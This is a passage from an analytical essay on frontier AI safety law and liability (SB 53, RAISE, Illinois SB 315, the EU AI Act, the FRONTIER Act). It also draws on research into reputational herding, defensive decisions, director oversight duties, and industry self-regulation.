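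That phrase only requires the company to explain its approach. No agency has to approve the framework, and following the consensus doesn't protect the company from a lawsuit. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish or follow a framework, or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of the total.

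SB 53 may matter more in private lawsuits. A company that breaks its own safety policy may now also have violated the statute, which would let a plaintiff argue negligence per se. In California, that doctrine creates only a rebuttable presumption of negligence. It is unclear whether courts will apply it to rules a company wrote for itself, but if they do, publishing a detailed framework will be riskier than publishing a vague one.

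An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, posted on the State Senate's website, banned developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." A court could therefore have found a company's safeguards too weak even if the company had followed its own plan and every rival had the same safeguards. The law as amended in 2026 drops this ban and largely follows California's, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments also removed a yearly outside audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the removal to months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. As a result, the state does not judge whether companies' safeguards are adequate, but the law gives companies no immunity from private suits.

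Illinois's SB 315 restored the audit by requiring a yearly review by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as using the same core template as the other two states' laws. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

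The auditors' main job, however, is to check whether a company has followed its own framework, so an audit can expose decoupling but can't do much about a weak policy. An auditor can easily find a skipped test if Larch's maker has promised an outside test of every new version, but has much less to find if the company has promised to test "as appropriate".

Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reported an amendment clarifying that the law gives private citizens no new way to sue. Citizens can still sue for negligence, and a clean audit would help the company persuade a jury that it had been careful.

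### Europe's presumption of conformity

The EU AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign may rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, must show in some other adequate way that it complies.

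Signing the Code does not give a company a "presumption of conformity". Under the Act, a company gets that stronger protection by following European harmonized standards, technical standards that official bodies write at the European Commission's request. Where such a standard covers one of the Act's requirements, regulators must presume that a company following it meets that requirement.

The Commission judges whether companies comply. It can demand information, evaluate a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

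The Code also sets a standard above average practice. It uses "best practice" to mean what developers accept as working best, and "state of the art" to mean something beyond that. Signatories promise a state-of-the-art framework, so a company that only matched its rivals could fall short. But the Commission will find it hard to show that a better safeguard exists unless a company or researcher has already tried it.

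None of this protects a company from claims by people its model injures. A new EU directive on defective products covers software and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It lets a court presume that a product is defective if the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic now publish two documents

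Before these laws, OpenAI and Anthropic each had one voluntary frontier safety framework. Each now has a second document for regulators. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that can go beyond the law or differ from it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's framework under California law and a public summary of the one the European Code requires. OpenAI describes it as a way to meet "baseline legal requirements" and still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go further than the law.

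One explanation is decoupling, meaning that OpenAI writes one document to satisfy regulators and makes its decisions some other way. The text offers some support for this. The legal department oversees updates and decides which ones are necessary. OpenAI says it "may" ask outside experts for help but does not promise to. The document also covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections. The European Code requires companies to cover this risk, and the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework did not track it. OpenAI describes its work on the risk as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand. OpenAI may be right about monitoring, but it also seems to have included the category because it had to.

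A more generous explanation is that OpenAI is separating the legal minimum from its wider practice in good faith. The legal document and the Preparedness Framework both mention the same internal Safety Advisory Group, and the legal document refers readers to the Framework for details of how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. In the legal document, OpenAI also promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, though OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

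In some respects the legal document is broader. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the 2025 Preparedness Framework addressed thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The law left OpenAI little choice on this point, so the broader coverage is only weak evidence against the idea that the company simply wanted to commit itself to less.

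The texts fit honest separation somewhat better, but they cannot rule out decoupling, which depends on what staff do. The best evidence would be a case where the voluntary framework was stricter than the legal one and following it was expensive. OpenAI's pause over Astra does not qualify, because both documents rank finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems as the most dangerous level of hacking ability.

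Keeping its legal framework separate from its Preparedness Framework benefits OpenAI, even if it does so in good faith. California can fine OpenAI for breaking a promise in the legal framework. If the promise appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the state can act only if OpenAI has misled the public about its risks or how it manages them. A company that wanted to make its stricter promises binding could copy them into its legal framework.

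### What Congress might change

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bring private verification into federal law. Large developers would have to publish a framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside organization to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. That organization would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months.

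This goes further than the state laws, because someone outside the company would judge the actual safeguards. But the bill's test is fairly easy to pass: a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Larch would bring $500 billion in benefits and $50 billion in expected catastrophic harm, and a $1 billion safeguard would prevent $25 billion of that harm. Larch would pass without the safeguard, even though leaving it out would be negligent under Hand's formula. Larch's maker could then show a favorable report to a jury deciding whether the company was negligent, although the report wouldn't cover that question.

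The developer would have to respond to the verifier's recommendations within two weeks. The bill lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for failures such as denying the verifier access or misrepresenting the facts. These penalties don't clearly apply to a developer that openly declines to make a recommended change, although the Commerce Department could write rules requiring such changes. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

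The bill gives immunity to verifiers but not to developers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need especially strong evidence. A verifier could still lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to look hard for problems, but also to recommend every precaution they can think of, since a long list protects them if anything goes wrong.

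Federal law can also shield companies by overriding, or preempting, state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked many ordinary lawsuits. Patients could not sue over the design of a federally approved device if their claims would have required more of the manufacturer than federal rules did. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Unlike the device law, it expressly preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. Negligence law should therefore still apply, and a jury could still find the whole industry careless.

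The preemption clause is still changing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft, and the version introduced in July was narrower. On November 19, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

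The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge the laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on its theory that federal law already overrides some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power. As of late November no federal statute had settled the matter, so companies still had to plan for the state laws.

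| Law or bill | What the company must do | Who judges whether it is good enough | What protection it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (not passed by its planned start date) | Publish a model card as rigorous as its peers' and other documents | A court, after someone sues | Immunity for errors when professionals use the model, unless reckless or willful |
| Illinois SB 3444 (proposed) | Publish a safety protocol and a report, or accept EU rules or a federal agreement | Nobody in advance | Immunity for the largest harms, unless intentional or reckless |
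| California SB 813 (early version) | Get certified | A private panel designated by the state | A defense against injury and property claims |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (enacted) | Publish a framework and follow it | Mostly the company | No immunity |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | The same, with a yearly audit | Mostly the company; the auditor checks that it follows its framework | No immunity |
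| EU AI Act (in force) | Assess and reduce severe risks | The European Commission | An accepted way to show compliance; a presumption if it follows harmonized standards |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Publish and follow a framework; the largest developers also need outside verification | A licensed verifier, for the largest developers | No immunity for developers; some protection from new state rules |

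## Weighing what the people who decide stand to lose

Lawsuits and statutes apply to companies, but individuals decide what a company does. At the maker of Larch, the hypothetical model, a safety lead may ask for one more test before release. A lawyer comments on the wording of the request, an executive compares the delay with a rival's launch date, and the directors hear about it later, if at all. Any of them could lose their job or reputation over a choice that was right for the public.

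In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes described this problem among professional investors, concluding that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." He thought that investors who look far ahead do the most for the public but attract the most criticism wherever a committee, a board or a bank manages the money. Their colleagues consider them rash, and success confirms that impression. If they fail in the short run, which is likely, they get little mercy.

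### How copying protects a reputation

Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) models this behavior mathematically. Two managers decide in turn whether to make an investment, and the second sees what the first chose before deciding. Each manager is either "smart" or "dumb", and nobody knows which, including the managers. Each privately receives a hint about whether the investment will turn out well. A smart manager's hint is usually right, while a dumb manager's is noise. Afterward, everyone learns how the investment turned out and forms an opinion of both managers.

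The managers in this model care only about their reputations, not about profits. The model also assumes that two smart managers always receive the same hint. Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding* that smart managers observe a piece of the same truth, while dumb ones observe unrelated noise. Agreeing with a colleague is therefore a sign of ability. Finally, the model assumes that smart and dumb managers are equally likely to receive a favorable hint, so managers cannot tell from a hint whether they are smart or dumb.

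Suppose half of all managers are smart, the investment has an even chance of success, and a smart manager's hint is right 80% of the time. A manager who decides alone should follow the hint. Observers will then, on average, put the chance that this manager is smart at 50%, compared with 40% for a manager who goes against it.

Now suppose the first manager has declined to invest and the second has a favorable hint. The two hints cancel out, so the investment is an even bet again. The table shows how likely observers will think it is that the second manager is smart, if they assume both managers follow their hints. The last column repeats the calculation for a harder problem, in which even smart managers are right only 60% of the time.

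| How the second manager's choice turns out | Smart managers are right 80% of the time | Smart managers are right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right, along with the first manager | 65% | 62% |
| Right, alone | 53% | 40% |
| Wrong, along with the first manager | 46% | 57% |
| Wrong, alone | 13% | 27% |

If the second manager follows the hint, being right alone and being wrong alone are equally likely, and the average is 33% in both columns. Copying the first manager raises the average to 56% in the easier case and 60% in the harder one, so the second manager copies, and the company does not benefit from what that manager knew.

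Keynes's remark holds only in the harder case, where being wrong along with the other manager (57%) is better for a manager's reputation than being right alone (40%). When smart managers are right 80% of the time, being right alone is still slightly better than being wrong together. So people have most reason to prefer conventional failure in fields where even the best experts do little better than chance, and forecasting catastrophes from a new AI model is probably such a field. Observers may also never find out who was right, because most years pass without a catastrophe whatever anyone decides. In that case, they can judge the two managers only by whether they agreed. In this example, observers would put the chance of being smart at 60% for a manager who agreed and 33% for one who did not, however accurate smart managers are.

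*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) showed that herding usually doesn't depend on smart managers receiving related hints. It was a comment on the original paper by Scharfstein and Stein, who believed that it did. Suppose the investment was slightly more likely to succeed than fail from the start, and the first manager invests. A second manager with an unfavorable hint will still think success more likely, and will invest to look like someone who had a favorable hint. In a long enough line of managers, this copying is certain to begin at some point.

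Ottaviani and Sørensen distinguish this from statistical herding, in which people who care only about results copy each other because earlier choices carry information. A safety team that adopts a rival's filter may believe that the rival tested it well, which can be a good reason to adopt it. But in either kind of herding, people who copy stop revealing what they privately know. If twelve companies use the same safeguard, an outsider should not count that as twelve independent judgments in its favor, because most of the companies may have copied the two or three that judged it for themselves.

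In *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, Zwiebel (1995) gives another reason to avoid unusual choices: they are harder to judge. Suppose a manager chose the standard filter, and a new jailbreak defeats it at every company. The manager's boss can see that everyone had the same bad luck. If an unusual filter fails, the boss has nothing to compare it with and cannot tell bad luck from bad judgment. In Zwiebel's model, most managers may therefore reject an innovation even if it makes them more likely to reach any given level of performance.

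The exceptions are managers of very high and very low ability. The best managers can accept a less accurate assessment of their ability because they are unlikely to be dismissed, and the worst have little to gain from an accurate one. If AI companies worked the same way, new safeguards would come from people in secure positions and a few with little left to lose, while most of the industry waited.

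### An official who picks the more dangerous practice

A simple example shows how this can raise the risk to the public. An official at an AI company has to choose between the standard way of testing models, which is followed by harm 2% of the time, and an unusual way, which is followed by harm 1% of the time. If harm occurs after standard testing, the company dismisses the official in only 20% of cases, because any competent person would have done the same. If it occurs after the unusual testing, the company dismisses the official in 80% of cases, because someone has to explain why the company did things differently.

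The official's risk of dismissal is 2% × 20% = 0.4% under the standard practice and 1% × 80% = 0.8% under the unusual one. An official who wants to keep the job picks the standard practice, which is twice as dangerous for everyone else. The unusual practice would also be safer for the official only if it brought the risk of harm below 0.5%, a quarter of the standard level.

This is a defensive decision, one that best protects the decision maker even though another option would be better for the people affected. The official may not notice making it, because "we should follow established practice" sounds like caution. A shared standard could help, because if every company adopted the better practice, it would become the conventional one and the official's risk of dismissal would fall to 1% × 20% = 0.2%. Officials and the public would both be safer, but no official wants to switch first.

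The result depends on how unequal the blame is. If the company dismissed the official after 30% of harms under the unusual practice, the personal risk would be 0.3% and the official would choose the better practice. The result also assumes that the official cares only about dismissal. If losing the job would cost the official $1 million, the expected loss is $4,000 under the standard practice and $8,000 under the unusual one, so a $5,000 bonus for being ahead of the industry would change the choice. An official whose conscience would lead them to pay more than $400,000 to prevent the harm would also choose the better practice. Because harm is rare, small yearly rewards and penalties can easily matter more than the blame after a disaster. Those penalties include the ordinary ones for extra caution, such as an annoyed boss and a late launch.

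### Do people really decide this way?

Stock analysts offer a partial test, because their forecasts of company earnings are public and soon turn out right or wrong. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning forecasts far from the consensus, even after accounting for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. Clement and Tse (2005) found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones, but also that boldness was more common among analysts with a good record. Some inexperienced analysts may therefore have stayed close to the consensus because they had good reason to doubt their own judgment.

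Evidence from managers is more direct but self-reported. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They explained what a defensive decision is and asked the managers how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component". The average was 2.5. Eighty percent of the managers reported at least one, and 17% reported at least five. The numbers were similar at all levels of the hierarchy.

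The managers also gave examples. One had been fairly sure that an outside applicant would do a job better but hired the internal candidate because of pressure from superiors. Another, to avoid a confrontation, kept a senior manager who was damaging the team, and some services stalled for 16 months. Managers were avoiding conflict in 35% of the examples and giving in to superiors in 19%. Most did not see legal consequences as an important reason.

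That last finding matters for AI companies because a safety lead who wants to delay a release is far more likely to face an impatient executive than a lawsuit. If safety leads resemble these managers, they copy other companies more because "everyone else does it this way" ends an argument at work than because they fear being sued, and a change in liability law would do little to reduce this copying.

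The survey has limits. The administration had about 20,000 managers, and superiors passed the invitation down to subordinates, so people who expected embarrassing answers could stop it from going further. Artinger and colleagues think the true figures are probably higher for this reason, and because people underreport their own bad conduct. But "a defensive component" is a loose phrase that could cover a decision with only a trace of self-protection. German civil servants also differ from AI company staff in pay, job security and much else.

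Defensive decisions were less common in teams that looked for the causes of a failure instead of someone to blame. A survey alone cannot show that the team's approach caused the difference, but a later experiment gives this explanation some support. In *Coping with uncertainty* (2025), 315 managers in a large organization made more defensive decisions when an invented scenario combined a team in which it was risky to admit mistakes with a leader who lacked authenticity. Either a safer team or a more authentic leader was enough to prevent the increase. The official in the example above would therefore choose differently at a company that investigated accidents without looking for a culprit, even if the industry standard stayed the same.

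### What doctors do when they fear a lawsuit

Researchers have studied defensive decisions most thoroughly in medicine, where doctors mainly fear lawsuits and the standard of care is largely what other doctors do. In 2003, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits* (2005) reported that 93% said they practiced defensive medicine. Of those who described their latest defensive act, 43% had ordered imaging that the patient did not need. Of all the doctors surveyed, 42% had restricted their work in the previous three years, for instance by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients with complicated problems.

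These specialists faced an unusually high risk of being sued, during a crisis in the state's malpractice insurance, and doctors who dislike lawsuits have some reason to exaggerate how much lawsuits change what they do. Spending records don't rely on doctors' own accounts. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, used data on all elderly patients in Medicare, the federal insurance program, treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Where states passed reforms that directly reduced liability pressure, medical spending fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. This suggests that doctors had been spending that money mostly to protect themselves.

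Later research has weakened this conclusion. A review, *Defensive Medicine*, reports that studies using the same method and type of patient did not confirm the result. Another review, *Defensive healthcare practice*, cites a survey of the research in which about half the studies linked legal reforms to lower spending and half found no significant effect. The Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine, Revisited* found evidence that limits on damages in the 2000s led to higher spending in the part of Medicare that pays doctors.

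A cleaner comparison comes from the American military, whose active-duty members cannot sue over negligent care at military hospitals. Their relatives can sue, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences, along with closures of base hospitals that forced patients to go elsewhere, to estimate the effect of immunity from lawsuits. They found suggestive evidence that immunity lowers spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

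A 5% effect is compatible with a survey in which 93% of doctors admit to the practice, because nearly every doctor could order an unnecessary scan now and then without changing the total bill very much. Similarly, even if almost everyone at AI companies made a few defensive choices, most safeguards could still be useful.

Defensive medicine may also protect doctors from malpractice claims. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine 'Work'?* compared doctors who spent different amounts on similar patients. Among internal medicine doctors, 1.5% of the lowest-spending fifth faced a malpractice claim the following year, compared with 0.3% of the highest-spending fifth. The pattern held in six of the seven specialties studied. Part of the difference may be due to extra care preventing real mistakes, but a doctor who wants to avoid claims has reason to order the extra tests either way.

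Doctors who feel threatened mostly add precautions that others will recognize, and they avoid difficult cases. An AI company acting the same way would run more of the familiar tests, write longer reports, and show little interest in risks that no rival has looked into. Some of the extra tests would find real dangers, just as some unnecessary scans find tumors. The analogy is weakest on legal liability, because patients often sue doctors by name, whereas someone hurt by an AI model will nearly always sue the company.

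### What directors owe, and why a weak system can protect them

Directors have their own legal duty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent company are all incorporated in Delaware, whose courts developed this duty in a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company. Caremark had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent those payments. The judge, William Allen, approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing important information to the board.

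Delaware's highest court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can be liable if they completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Both require bad faith, so a board that honestly tries but does it badly is not liable on these grounds. Most Delaware companies also exempt their directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. Allen thought this might be the hardest kind of claim for a shareholder to win.

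*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how directors can still face a lawsuit over safety. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had found the bacterium listeria in its plants several times before an outbreak in 2015 killed three people. Managers knew about the findings, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such problems. The company pointed out that it followed food safety regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The court let the case go ahead anyway because neither fact showed that the directors had tried to oversee food safety themselves.

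Suppose two companies are developing models like Larch. The first has a board committee on AI safety that meets every quarter, reads a two-page summary of some poor tests and keeps careful minutes. The second has no committee, but its directors know the subject well and often talk to the testers over lunch. The second board may understand the danger much better. After a catastrophe, though, the first board could produce its minutes, while the second would have to persuade a judge that informal conversations amounted to a system of oversight.

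The rule against ignoring warnings can make a good testing system riskier for directors than a mediocre one. Thorough testing produces more alarming results, and shareholders can later accuse the board of ignoring any of them. Vague summaries rarely contain a clear warning. A board that acted on its warnings would face little risk, so this is a problem only for directors who expect to overrule their testers.

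Judges have sensible reasons to ask for so little. They know less about ice cream or AI than the directors do, and if they punished directors every time a system failed, few competent people would agree to serve on a board. Even a basic system can do a lot of good. If Blue Bell's managers had been obliged to report listeria to the board, a director might have asked why the plants were still running.

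The threat of being sued is serious enough to get directors' attention, but they rarely pay with their own money. In 2021, after two crashes of the 737 Max, Boeing's directors settled a similar case for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that senior officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas, so an AI company's head of safety could face such a claim.

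The duty has two gaps for AI companies. It protects the company and its shareholders, so any damages go to the company and not to the victims. Courts have also applied it mainly to breaches of the law and have been reluctant to punish directors for taking business risks that are legal, however large. California's SB 53 narrows the second gap by making it a legal obligation to follow a published frontier safety framework. This makes a board easier to sue if it has no way of finding out whether the company follows its framework, but probably not if it receives regular reports on a weak framework.

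### What people inside AI companies have said

Nobody appears to have asked staff at AI companies how many of their decisions are defensive. The public evidence consists mostly of statements by former OpenAI employees, few of which address the question directly.

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint about commercial pressure fits the finding that managers give in to superiors, but he did not say that anyone chose safeguards for protection from blame. The same month, Helen Toner, a former director, said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The board's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside review had found that the old board did not dismiss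 Altman in 2023 over safety concerns. If Toner is right, OpenAI's directors lacked a reliable way to learn about its safety processes. Later that month, the board created a safety committee that included Altman. The committee became more independent when he left it in September.

The account closest to the dismissal example comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024. He had written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and had shared it with directors. He says OpenAI told him that this was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied it and accused him of leaking information. An outsider cannot settle that dispute, and a single case could not show how often such dismissals happen.

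These witnesses are also unusual. People who are content with their employer rarely publish a resignation statement, and those who fear for their careers tend to stay silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it and threatened to take back their shares if they refused. In an open letter that June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. The lack of testimony about defensive decisions is therefore weak evidence that such decisions are rare.

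### Reasons to do more than other companies

Some people at AI companies have strong reasons to do more for safety than their rivals do. Many safety researchers took the job because they thought AI could be catastrophic. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Anyone who believes AI could cause extinction has more at stake than a job. In the dismissal example, a conscience worth $400,000 was enough to change the official's choice, and an official who feared for their own children's lives would have far more than that at stake.

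Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI, where he worked on governance, gives some indication of how much someone may give up for such a belief. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat and let him keep the shares. Well-known researchers can also find another job quickly, which makes dismissal less frightening, though the prospect of losing shares they have not yet earned makes it more so.

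A reputation for caution can also be valuable. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a company that presents itself as unusually careful, so a safety lead there might suffer more if the company fell to the industry average than if it stayed ahead. But a company protecting such a reputation has more reason to take precautions that outsiders can see, and they can see a published policy more easily than a well-run test.

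Good intentions may not stop people from making decisions to protect themselves. In *The effects of public service motivation, risk propensity and risk perception* (2022), a survey of 144 German public financial managers found no significant direct link between their motivation to serve the public and how defensively they made decisions. The sample is small, though, and the wish to serve the public is a milder motive than the fear that AI could cause extinction.

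Fear of catastrophe can even lead people to match their rivals. A director may approve a quick release with ordinary safeguards, believing it safer than letting a less careful company build the most dangerous model first. A safety lead may give way on one test to have some influence over the next. Either may be right, but both arguments also suit someone who wants to keep their job. People who reject these arguments may resign, as Leike and Kokotajlo did, and leave the next decision to colleagues more willing to go along.

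## Learning from shared standards in other industries

Trade associations have usually imposed safety or environmental codes on their members after the public stopped trusting the industry. Jennifer Nash compared such codes in the United States and found them only in industries that citizens and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. AI companies are writing their frameworks under similar suspicion. Some of the older codes have been in place for decades, long enough to check whether harm fell. Sociologists' theories of imitation can help identify what to look for.

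### Three pressures to copy

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (2000; first published in 1983), DiMaggio and Powell argued that managers in an established field make their organizations more alike even as they try to improve them. They attributed this to coercive, mimetic and normative pressures.

A charity that hires an accountant because tax law requires it to keep proper books is responding to coercive pressure. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to imitate others when it is unclear what works, as when Japan's government sent officials to study the French army and the British navy in the late nineteenth century. Normative pressure comes from professions. For example, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) describes how psychologists developed a theory of personnel selection and certified specialists in it, after which personnel departments appeared in organizations of every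 kind.

DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations to be most alike when they depend on the same source of money, have vague goals, use poorly understood technology and employ many professionals. Their theory would be less credible if companies copied each other less when they understood their technology poorly, or if they promptly dropped a common practice once evidence showed that it failed.

Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker tested a related idea in 1983, using American cities that began to hire staff by examination instead of patronage. Early on, a city's own circumstances, such as its size and its share of immigrants, helped predict whether it would adopt the reform. These circumstances became less predictive over time, which may mean that later cities adopted the reform simply because others had. But the pattern could also mean that later cities had learned from the early ones that the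 reform worked.

### The policy and the work

The idea of decoupling comes from Meyer and Rowan's paper. They noticed that many organizations survive by having the right departments, professionals and procedures, even if nobody can show that these produce results. A hospital's standing depends much more on treating a sick worker by accepted methods than on whether the worker recovers. Because close inspection would only create a public record of failure, managers keep goals vague, leave the work to professionals, collect little data on results, and turn inspection into a ceremony. Meyer and Rowan also noted that using an accepted technique "avoids claims of negligence".

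Meyer and Rowan did not think this was fraud. Staff who believe in the organization often make things work in ways the official procedure doesn't describe. The theory applies less where outsiders can judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit its maker, but Meyer and Rowan observed that it is harder to discredit a school by inspecting its graduates.

The theory would be wrong about an industry if companies with the same written policy also did the same work, or if they regularly volunteered figures showing that their policies had failed. Anthropic's published list of its own lapses is a small piece of evidence against the theory.

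### When judges accept the policy as proof

American civil rights statutes ban discrimination at work but don't tell employers which offices or procedures to set up to prevent it. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, employers devised their own compliance structures, such as antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), found that federal judges increasingly treated these structures as signs that an employer had obeyed the law. Employers thus helped define the standard by which courts judged them.

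Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, then looked at who won, using a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 coded by trained law students. They counted a judge as deferring only if the judge treated a structure as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. In one of their examples, *Leopold v. Baccarat*, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. Company policy required her to complain first to that supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

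Such deference appeared in 20% to 30% of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. Employees won at least a partial victory in 43% of cases in the whole sample. Each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it cut the odds of this by about two-thirds, which would lower a 43% chance to about 20%. A structure that the judge had examined and approved helped the employer only slightly more, lowering the employee's chance to about 19%.

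When judges examined such policies, they found them inadequate almost as often as adequate, so trusting them without examination may not be a harmless shortcut. Judges may have looked hardest at the suspicious ones, so this doesn't show that half of all policies were bad. Other research that Krieger and colleagues cite found that diversity training did little for women and minorities, while hiring and promotion goals increased their numbers in management when someone held the company accountable for meeting them.

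The study cannot show that deference decided the cases, because a judge may decide for the employer first and then mention the policy to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues concede this but note that the link between deference and rulings for employers was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favored employees more. The link also held in rulings where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee. The researchers' theory would be doubtful if deference had not increased as the structures spread, or if judges had deferred mainly to structures with a record of working.

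Hurwitz and Lu found much less deference in cases about technical standards, where compliance almost never won a case by itself. This may be because an engineer can examine the machine after a forklift accident, whereas discrimination often depends on an employer's intentions, which a court can't see. An AI catastrophe would leave plenty of damage to examine, but the court would also have to judge how carefully the company had handled a risk that nobody could measure, and a judge might well use the company's policies to help decide.

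*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's later book, raises the question of when such symbolic structures might be effective. Records of pollution, accidents and deaths provide some answers.

### Which companies join first

Comparing the members of a safety program with non-members can be misleading, because companies choose whether to join. Suppose careful chemical plants have 2 accidents a year per 100 plants, careless ones have 6, and a safety program has no effect on either. If 80% of the plants that join are careful but only 20% of those that stay out are, members will have 2.8 accidents per 100 plants and non-members 5.2. The program will seem to cut accidents by almost half. If careless plants join first because they want protection from blame, a program that works can look useless or even harmful.

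Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same plants over time or by matching each member with a similar non-member. They can also look for what economists call an instrument, something that pushes companies to join but doesn't otherwise affect safety. The cleanest method is to randomly choose who adopts the standard and when. Of the standards described here, only the surgical checklist has been tested this way.

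### What Responsible Care did for the chemical industry

The main American trade association for chemical makers launched a program called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no limits on emissions. Companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress each year, with no outside check required. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had not expelled anyone for falling short when King and Lenox studied the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

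King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then calculated whether each plant released more than expected for its size and type of product. Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations they improved more slowly. This difference was no longer statistically clear when King and Lenox compared firms and plants with their own earlier records, so they did not conclude that the program had done harm.

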